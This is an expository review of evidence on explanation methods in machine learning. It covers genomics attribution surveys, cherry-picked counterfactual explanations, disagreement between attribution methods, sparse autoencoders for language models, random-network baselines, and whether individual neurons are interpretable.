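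Faithfulness matters more directly when the task is to predict the model's behaviour. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants use heatmaps to learn how an AI sorts examples into two classes. The researchers set each heatmap's overlap with the part of the data that separates the classes to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. An inaccurate heatmap directs participants to the wrong evidence about the AI. A doctor making a diagnosis instead needs evidence about the patient, and an unfaithful heatmap can provide it by marking a tumour the network ignored.

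Nady and colleagues also make a claim about faithfulness, concluding from the radiologists' review that their lung cancer network relied on the features doctors use and not on irrelevant artefacts. Even if the heatmaps had caused the entire rise to 99.9% accuracy, that would not show which features the network used. Testing the claim would require editing those features in the scans, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

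## Genome models and the reporting of successful examples

Researchers train neural networks to predict how DNA behaves in a cell, then use explanation methods to learn which letters of the DNA matter. In one common task, a network predicts whether a stretch of DNA is bound by a particular transcription factor, a protein that helps to switch genes on or off. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a pattern of letters called a motif, usually fewer than 20 letters long. A feature attribution gives every letter a score, and if the network recognises the motif, the motif's letters should score highest.

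Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) write in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that such scores often reveal binding motifs. Papers commonly support this kind of claim with a few sequences in which the motif stands out. A reader can't judge those examples without knowing how many others the researchers looked at.

### What 3,575 genomics papers report

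Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, searched a large database of published research for abstracts that mentioned genomics, machine learning, and either interpretability or an explanation method. They found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract from each full text how the researchers had used and checked explanations, and then to check its answers against the text in a second pass.

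Of these papers, 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, in which someone looks at the scores and judges whether they make sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, ran laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, and typically did not mention whether the researchers had examined other examples or found any that did not match.

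The language model's answers seem fairly reliable. One of the three researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, and these labels matched the model's for the number of methods in all 100 papers, the type of check in 96, the number of examples in 97 and whether the paper reported a failure in 99. This is a much better check than the one in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who verified 25 answers. The check is weakest for laboratory experiments, since only about three in a random 100 papers would include one.

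The search is a larger source of doubt. Its terms included "attention mechanism", which is a common component of neural networks, and "interpretability", which some abstracts mention only as future work. One of the ten worked examples that Zhou and colleagues gave the language model was a paper that mentioned interpretability only in this way and used no explanation method. They calculated every percentage from the full 3,575 papers and did not describe removing such papers, so the rates among papers that use explanations are probably somewhat different.

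Claims about what a model computes don't need laboratory experiments, so the low rate of experiments is not a fault in every paper. The survey did not separate these claims from claims about biology. The lack of reported failures is harder to excuse because it matters for both kinds of claim.

### Five proteins, three models and five methods

Zhou and colleagues then tested explanation methods on far more sequences than papers usually show. They chose five transcription factors from ENCODE, a public collection of genome experiments. They expected any valid method to succeed with CTCF and MAX, whose motifs they describe as long and clear. GATA1 has a motif of only about six letters. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network might predict their binding from the overall mix of letters without recognising a motif.

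The researchers trained three genome models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3, on about 289,000 sequences and held out one chromosome for testing. They explained the models with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and two methods common in biology, in silico mutagenesis (ISM) and the categorical Jacobian. ISM changes the DNA sequence one letter at a time and records how the output changes. The categorical Jacobian measures how strongly a change at one position alters the model's predictions for the other positions.

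The methods often disagreed. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the letters in each sequence by the size of their scores and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of methods. The average correlation ranged from −0.021, for Integrated Gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for ISM and LIME. DNABERT-2, one of the models, may have lowered these averages, since it predicted MAX binding with only 58.7% accuracy and may have learned little for the methods to explain.

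Rank correlation also makes disagreement look worse when most inputs are unimportant. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example of two methods that explain why a model judged a seven-word film review positive. Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 in one and 0.80 in the other. They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but rank them in opposite orders. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, while Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43. Spearman's rank correlation, which Zhou and colleagues used, would be −0.25. Most letters in a DNA sequence lie outside the motif, so the order of unimportant letters could affect Zhou and colleagues' results in the same way.

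A second measure avoids most of this problem by comparing only each method's 20 highest-scoring letters. It divides the number of letters on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, averaged 0.494, which means they shared about 13 of their top 20 letters, or roughly two thirds. Two lists of 20 that share 13 letters contain 27 different letters, and 13 ÷ 27 is 0.48. The other pairs shared fewer. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

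In removal tests, which replaced the highest-scoring letters with a neutral symbol, the best method depended on the protein and the measure. For CTCF with NTv3, removing letters in the order ISM ranked them made the model's output fall fastest. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores for most proteins. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods had deletion scores close to 1, the worst possible value, because the model kept predicting binding as letters were removed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found what drove those predictions. The evidence may instead have been spread over the whole sequence, as the share of G and C would be. If so, removing any short list of letters would have had little effect. A comparison with a random ranking would have helped to separate these explanations.

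Finally, they measured how well the explanations located the motif. They found the stretch of DNA of the same length as the known motif that had the highest total score, and calculated how much of the motif it covered. With NTv3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 for every method. For MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the methods did poorly even on one of the two proteins that Zhou and colleagues had considered easy. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences had an overlap close to zero.

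Zhou and colleagues knew the motif positions in over 88,000 sequences, but this total includes the training sequences. Their description implies that the overlap scores come only from the test chromosome. If so, the scores probably cover about 60 sequences for SP1 and 80 for TBP. Sixty sequences are enough to show that success was rare, but too few to compare five methods closely.

### Whether the explanation or the model missed the motif

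A highlighted region outside the motif can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the explanation is right and the model did not use the motif. Judging by the numbers Zhou and colleagues report, the second possibility seems likely for SP1 and TBP. The table below assumes that each protein binds half of its sequences. The last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary model that predicts binding if and only if a sequence contains a known motif.

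| Protein | Median motif overlap (NTv3) | Sequences with a known motif | Accuracy of NTv3 | Accuracy from known motifs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Above 0.5 | 41% | 95.0% | 91% |
| GATA1 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | 35% | 94.1% | 85% |
| MAX | 0.2 to 0.4 | 26% | 88.5% | 76% |
| SP1 | Near zero | 11% | 87.2% | 61% |
| TBP | Near zero | 5% | 85.3% | 55% |

For CTCF, a model could get most of its accuracy from the known motifs. For TBP, known motifs alone would raise accuracy only from 50% to 55%, yet NTv3 reached 85.3%. NTv3 must have learned something else about the sequences that TBP binds, and it may have relied on that even in the few sequences with a known motif. A faithful explanation would then have highlighted something other than the motif. Zhou and colleagues warn elsewhere that accurate models can exploit the mix of letters in a sequence, but they treat the low overlap mainly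 as a failure of the explanation methods.

The known motifs are also less certain than the word "known" suggests. They come from a database of about 56 million predicted binding sites from nine species, described in *UniBind* (Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues, 2021). The predictions combine computation with laboratory experiments that find the regions of DNA a protein binds. NTv3 may therefore have recognised real binding sites that are missing from the database. If an explanation highlighted one of these sites, the overlap score would count the explanation as a failure.

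Editing the input could settle much of this, as with the copyright tag in the horse picture. Researchers could shuffle the letters within a known motif, which would destroy the pattern but keep the mix of letters. If the model's output then fell sharply, an explanation that ignored the motif would be wrong.

Researchers can also test explanation methods on data containing signals they planted themselves. *BaGGLS* uses random DNA sequences with real motifs inserted and labels them by whether the motifs are present, which gives a ground truth that real DNA can't provide. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* adds artificial genetic variants to data for predicting people's height. Every method found all the planted variants whose effects simply added up. The methods did less well with recessive variants, which have an effect only when a person inherits two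 copies, and with variants whose effects depend on each other. These weaker results don't show whether the explanation methods missed the more complicated effects or the networks had not learned them.

### How selection produces good examples

Zhou and colleagues report that LIME failed far more often than it succeeded for most of these proteins. They print one sequence in which its scores peak exactly on the motif and another in which they peak elsewhere. A paper could still have shown convincing examples for most of the proteins, and a reader who saw only the successful sequence would get the wrong impression of LIME.

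Suppose that a method succeeds on 20% of sequences, and that researchers look at 50 sequences and publish three good examples. The probability that they find at least three is 1 minus the probabilities of finding none, one or two:

1 − 0.8⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴⁹) − (1,225 × 0.2² × 0.8⁴⁸) = 0.999

There are 1,225 possible pairs among 50 sequences. The researchers would expect about ten successes, so they could even choose the three that looked best.

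| Method's true success rate | At least three successes among 50 sequences | Three sequences chosen at random all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 51% |

When researchers select three successes to show, a method that works on 20% of sequences is almost as likely to supply them as one that works on 80%, so the examples barely help a reader tell the two methods apart. If they instead choose three sequences at random, success on all three is 64 times as likely with the better method. The results could look identical either way, so researchers can make the same figure much more informative by stating how they chose the examples, as Simonyan and colleagues did for their heatmaps.

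The survey can't show how often such selection happens, because a paper with three examples and no failures may come from researchers who looked at only three sequences. Selection also doesn't matter for every claim. One good example is enough to show that a method can find a motif, but the claim that it generally finds motifs requires a success rate. Researchers who use an explanation to choose a site for a laboratory experiment can test the explanation in that experiment.

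### Cherry-picked counterfactual explanations

Selection is also possible when there is only one case to explain. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as a higher income that would have got a rejected loan application accepted. Many changes usually have this effect, so a lender can choose which one to tell the applicant.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In one of their examples, a lender has rejected a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five changes would have led to approval, including these two:

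| Change that would have led to approval | Features changed | Total distance, after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Earning €28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes, it should give her the first one, which suggests that the model uses gender. To hide this, it can give her the second and claim afterwards that its criterion was the smallest distance. Both criteria are standard, so the claim would look reasonable.

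Hinns and colleagues simulated such a provider using census data and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations. The provider never disclosed an explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or relationship. An auditor with all the code could detect this from ten cases if the provider claimed to minimise distance. If it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor would find nothing wrong in the first ten cases and problems in only 8 of the first 100.

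Auditors often know less than this, so the researchers also tested whether common quality metrics would reveal the selection. These metrics measure how many features an explanation changes, how large the changes are and how realistic the result is. The researchers ran the model and DiCE with many different random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. They ran each version once with all features and once without the sensitive ones, and averaged the results over the same 500 people.

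In 25 of 100 matched pairs, DiCE changed fewer features on average when it couldn't use some of them, although one would expect this restriction to make explanations worse. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so removing some options can lead to a simpler answer. Changing the seed often affected the scores more than hiding the sensitive features did. An auditor with only one set of scores could not have told whether they came from deliberate selection or an unlucky seed.

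The metrics failed partly because they measure how small or realistic a change is, not which features it involves. Counting how many of the 500 explanations mentioned sex or marital status would probably have revealed more. Even a low count would not prove bad intent, since a lender trying to give useful advice may leave out features that applicants can't change.

Sharing code does not fully solve the problem, because an auditor who reruns it can confirm that it produces the published explanation but can't find out which other seeds, settings or methods the provider tried first. The same is true of a genomics paper that shares the code for its three examples. The simulation, which used one dataset and mainly one version of DiCE, shows that cherry-picking can be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that lenders do it.

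### When explanation methods disagree

Researchers can also be selective in their choice of explanation method, because different methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. One interviewee described two explanations of a rejected loan that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the rejection.

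Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs, and found that the amount of disagreement varied greatly. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. This measure is strict, because two methods that swap first and second place count as disagreeing about both words.

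In a separate online study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and decided which to rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0% of those involving it.

| Reason for preferring one explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, for example because of its theory or because it is newer | 33% |
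| The explanation matches intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% |

None of these reasons involves testing the explanation on the model, and relying on intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. One participant used the content of an explanation more carefully, noting that high scores for age and race could be a sign of biased data.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. The responses came from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five did not know what to do, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. This is good evidence that some practitioners lack a sound procedure, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

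Researchers disagree about what such conflicts mean. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one correct ranking of its inputs for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because methods define importance differently. This is generally right, as Wang and Wang's linear model illustrates. But the argument of Jukić and colleagues still holds when two methods estimate the same quantity, such as Shapley values, because at least one estimate must be poor if the two differ substantially.

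Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, claim that attribution methods disagree mostly because they compare an input with different baselines. In one example, the output is a sum of effects, and one variable adds its own value, which is 2 on average. When the variable equals 2, a method with a baseline of zero gives it a score of 2, while a method that uses the variable's average as the baseline gives it 0. Both scores are correct for their baselines, as with fill values in removal tests.

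They trained networks on artificial data and compared each variable's scores over 1,000 cases with its true effects. When they rescaled the variables to average zero, most methods agreed well with the true effects and with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not, but both were very good at telling which variables mattered.

This is good evidence that baselines cause much of the disagreement in simple problems. It is weaker evidence about large networks, because the artificial variables were unrelated to each other and did not interact. Koenen and Wright also measured whether a variable's scores rise and fall correctly from case to case, whereas the data scientists wanted to know which features matter most in one case. The methods can still conflict on that question, as Koenen and Wright found in the data on reoffending. They conclude that a ranking within one case can't show whether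 one feature is more important than another, which means many practitioners are reading more into these rankings than the methods provide.

The genome results fit this account fairly well. ISM and LIME, which alter letters and measure how the output changes, had the highest rank correlation of any pair. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which divide up the difference between the output and a baseline output, shared the most top letters. The categorical Jacobian, which measures links between positions, was in the pair with the lowest correlation. Part of the disagreement that Zhou and colleagues found is therefore to be expected even when the methods work correctly.

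Elangovan and Ting accept that explanations from different methods need not agree, but argue that a result from one method supports only a claim about importance as that method defines it. In their chest X-ray experiment, the overlap between one network's COVID-19 heatmaps before and after its final training was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with another. Either figure can be correct, but neither alone is enough to call the network's explanations stable or unstable.

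Agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness either, because similar methods can share the same fault. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make two gradient-based methods agree. Agreement on which of two features mattered more rose from 87% to 96% for those methods, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not targeted, while the networks became slightly less accurate. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. Because the training changed the networks, the agreement also can't show which explanation of the original network was right.

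## Sparse autoencoders: from persuasive examples to benchmarks

Genome researchers often support an explanation method with a few good examples, and early work on sparse autoencoders did much the same for language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a few active features from a very large set. Here, a feature is a pattern in the model's activity, not one of its inputs. Researchers give features labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", and each label is an explanation claim about what the model represents.

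### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the two parts of an SAE. An encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list z, which gives the strength of each feature, and a decoder uses z to build a copy of the activations, x̂. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, training minimises

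‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the number of active features, meaning those with nonzero strength, multiplied by λ, the penalty per active feature. Some other SAEs use the sum of the strengths instead of the number of active features, or keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly by giving the first two features strengths of 3 and 4, or by giving the third a strength of 5. If λ is 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so training favours the second.

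Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder's directions, not the encoder's weights, as the features. Some encoder weights may only cancel noise, as the weight on age did in the blood pressure example.

Researchers can also test a feature by changing its strength, which they call steering. They set the strength to a chosen value, decode the result, add back whatever the SAE failed to copy, and let the model continue. If the model starts writing about bridges, the feature's direction influences its output. Steering is an experiment on the model, like removing the copyright tag, but a very high strength can push the activations far outside their normal range.

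### Labels and readability scores

An SAE often has tens of thousands of unlabeled features, so researchers use software to collect the passages that activate each feature most and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then test the description, for example by fuzzing, in which the model sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

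A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model uses the feature or that the feature came from training. Scores can also be misleadingly high if they are based only on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this by scoring its features again on randomly selected passages.

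### The early evidence

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of the first large studies, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in 2023. They trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model, and a human rater scored how well they could explain the model's neurons and the SAE features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Automatic readability scores also distinguished the trained model well from a random one.

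In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. Their best-known example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its strength far above normal, the model responded as if it were the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature's direction affects the model's output. But examples of one feature, or even several dozen, can't show how many of the millions of others have accurate labels.

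### Readable features in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readability scores depend on what a model has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for heatmaps. The tests used public language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

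They made three kinds of random model. One had the weights from before training, one had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one was the same as the second but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same token gave a different input each time. They trained SAEs on each version and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

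| Version of the model | Readability score | Tokens that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | More varied in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to the trained model in many settings | Usually one or a few |
| Trained, with noise in place of tokens | Near chance | Highly varied |

The results were similar when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the number of features. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues used a model with only one layer, which may explain why they could easily tell trained and random models apart by score.

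A random network can produce readable features because it treats a given word consistently. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z is a list of a few active features and D contains their directions. After a layer multiplies them by random weights W, they become

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find the original features. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

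In an untrained model, for example, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". These descriptions may be correct, because even a random network's activity depends on which word it receives. But since trained and random networks give similar results here, a high average readability score does not show that an SAE has found learned concepts. As with Yona and Greenfeld's digits, this similarity does not prove that the method has failed.

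Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not appear in the average scores. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread over more tokens. Only the trained models had a group of features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. These features respond to many words that have something in common, which is closer to what people mean by a concept. High entropy alone would not have identified them, because the features in the noise control also responded to many tokens but had no describable pattern.

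Labels for features in trained models can also be broader than the evidence behind them. Heap and colleagues print three passages for a feature whose label was about economic concepts, development and business. The feature was active on the word "Development" in all three passages, and also on "Authority" in one. The label may be right, but the passages would fit a feature for the word "Development" almost as well.

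### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering towards a concept. It tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so the SAEs already had a feature for every concept.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations towards a concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

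3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer about bridges gets 0 if it ignores the instruction.

The best way to get the model to include a concept in its output was to ask it to, followed by finetuning (further training). For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

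This is good evidence against using these SAEs when someone already knows which concept they want. The comparison does not test discovery, because the trained methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas SAEs learn without labels. The detection test may also slightly favour trained methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing the concept, and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a classifier could partly learn to distinguish the two models' writing. Wu and colleagues limited this problem by adding difficult counterexamples that GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

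Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels and poor choices of features caused much of the SAEs' failure at steering. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics. A feature matched the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on most posts with that tag and few other posts. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

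With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs little compute, but still did worse than prompting. The result shows that some features steer well and that their labels matter. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose features partly because they seemed likely to steer well, while AxBench fixed the concepts first. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs can steer a model towards whatever concept a user requests.

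Classification tests were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. It covered more than 100 datasets and included conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE classifiers performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

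Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear classifier trained on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of message, while classifiers limited to a few SAE features did worse. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. This evidence carries extra weight because the team had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want SAEs to succeed.

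### How the measures relate to each other

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built SAEBench, a benchmark that scores SAEs on eight measures. They tested more than 200 SAEs and found that better results on the usual measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs its input with a given number of active features, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was much better at separating concepts but slightly worse on the usual measures, so a researcher who used only those measures could have rejected it.

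Heap and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction accuracy and readability. On one Pythia model, they trained a very small SAE with at most four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than their standard SAE, but its features were about as readable. Readable features may therefore describe only a small part of what a model is doing.

Copying scores also have problems. One common score, loss recovered, compares the model's prediction error, or loss, when the SAE's copy replaces the real activations and when zeros replace them. If the normal loss is 2.0, and it rises to 12.0 with zeros and to 2.5 with the copy, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can mean that a language model performs much worse.

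Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is difficult. The criticism of the percentage doesn't depend on the exact estimate, because replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that even a poor copy looks good by comparison.

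### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity. A scan contains so many small regions that some will pass a statistical test by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) argues that many explanation methods make a comparable mistake. Feature attribution and SAEs, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

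For their demonstration, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of one layer at a time of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, which many researchers would take as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But probes on copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and probes on the trained layers were not significantly better. Random weights probably preserve enough information about which words are in a review for a probe to pick out words such as "awful".

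Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as the standard comparison. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many random ones, score each explanation, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so p could not be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer could reach significance only by beating all 20. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and with a simple correction for testing all of them, a layer could reach significance only if there were at least 239 random networks. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training made no difference, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

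Some findings did pass the test. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random networks. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and they scored about 25 standard deviations higher on its final layers than on a partly random version of the model.

A test with a 5% threshold can still let through up to 5% of false findings, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that no dead-salmon results can remain if the comparison networks are fully random. As with heatmaps, passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is right.

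### Why several explanations can fit the same model

Méloux and colleagues trace these problems to non-identifiability, meaning the evidence cannot single out one explanation. In their account, researchers first choose the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a way to measure error. The best explanation has the smallest average error over those questions. If two explanations tie for the smallest error, the task is non-identifiable.

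A network may contain two pathways, A and B, each able to produce the right answer alone. A researcher looking for a small part of the network that preserves its behaviour could report either pathway, and both would pass the same test. Removing only A would leave the output unchanged, so a researcher using a removal test could wrongly conclude that A played no part.

The activations (3, 4) also have two exact descriptions, one using two features and the other using one. Training favors the second because researchers chose to penalize active features, but the activations don't show that the model itself works that way. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not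 carry over to ordinary web text.

The non-identifiability argument is convincing against claims that an SAE has found *the* features of a model. It matters less to someone who wants to steer a model and needs only one description that works. Non-identifiability also doesn't explain every problem that Méloux and colleagues attribute to it. A probe's accuracy is a well-defined number, and the BERT result was misleading mainly because guessing was too weak a baseline. Méloux and colleagues accept that different purposes call for different explanations, but they want researchers to state their choices and report how uncertain the result is.

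### Uses that worked, and exploration

SAEs have beaten other methods in at least one practical case. Wu and colleagues cite a project that used SAE features to stop a model from using regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in its code. None of the alternatives tested was better at both preventing the expressions and preserving the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues also cite the project as a success, but they describe it as improving the model's use of regular expressions rather than preventing it.

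The main argument for SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody was looking for. Difference-in-means needs examples of a concept, so it can't reveal one that the researcher has not thought of. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, stresses that researchers need to train an SAE only once per model and can then search its features for anything unexpected with little extra computation. AxBench did not test this use. Lee and colleagues' criticisms also matter less for this use, because an unstable feature can still suggest a hypothesis to test in a separate experiment, as the heatmap of the copyright tag did.

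Anthropic was still developing SAEs in 2026. Its May *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether the feature will steer behaviour. If so, researchers could identify useful features without testing them all. The June *Circuits Updates* presented a new version of the SAE that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

### Whether individual neurons were already readable

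Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If this was correct, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network, and SAEs were the most popular tool for this.

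In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the example that introduced superposition, in which an image network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata argues that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example of the right kind. The many papers that cited this case did not add evidence by citing it.

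Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. One neuron came to respond to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata considers this a single growing pattern, but a stricter rater could call it two. Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a rough guide.

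*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of its neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is a better test because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text.

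In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron added the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron make it seem to mix unrelated subjects, but its effect is the same in both. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

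Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

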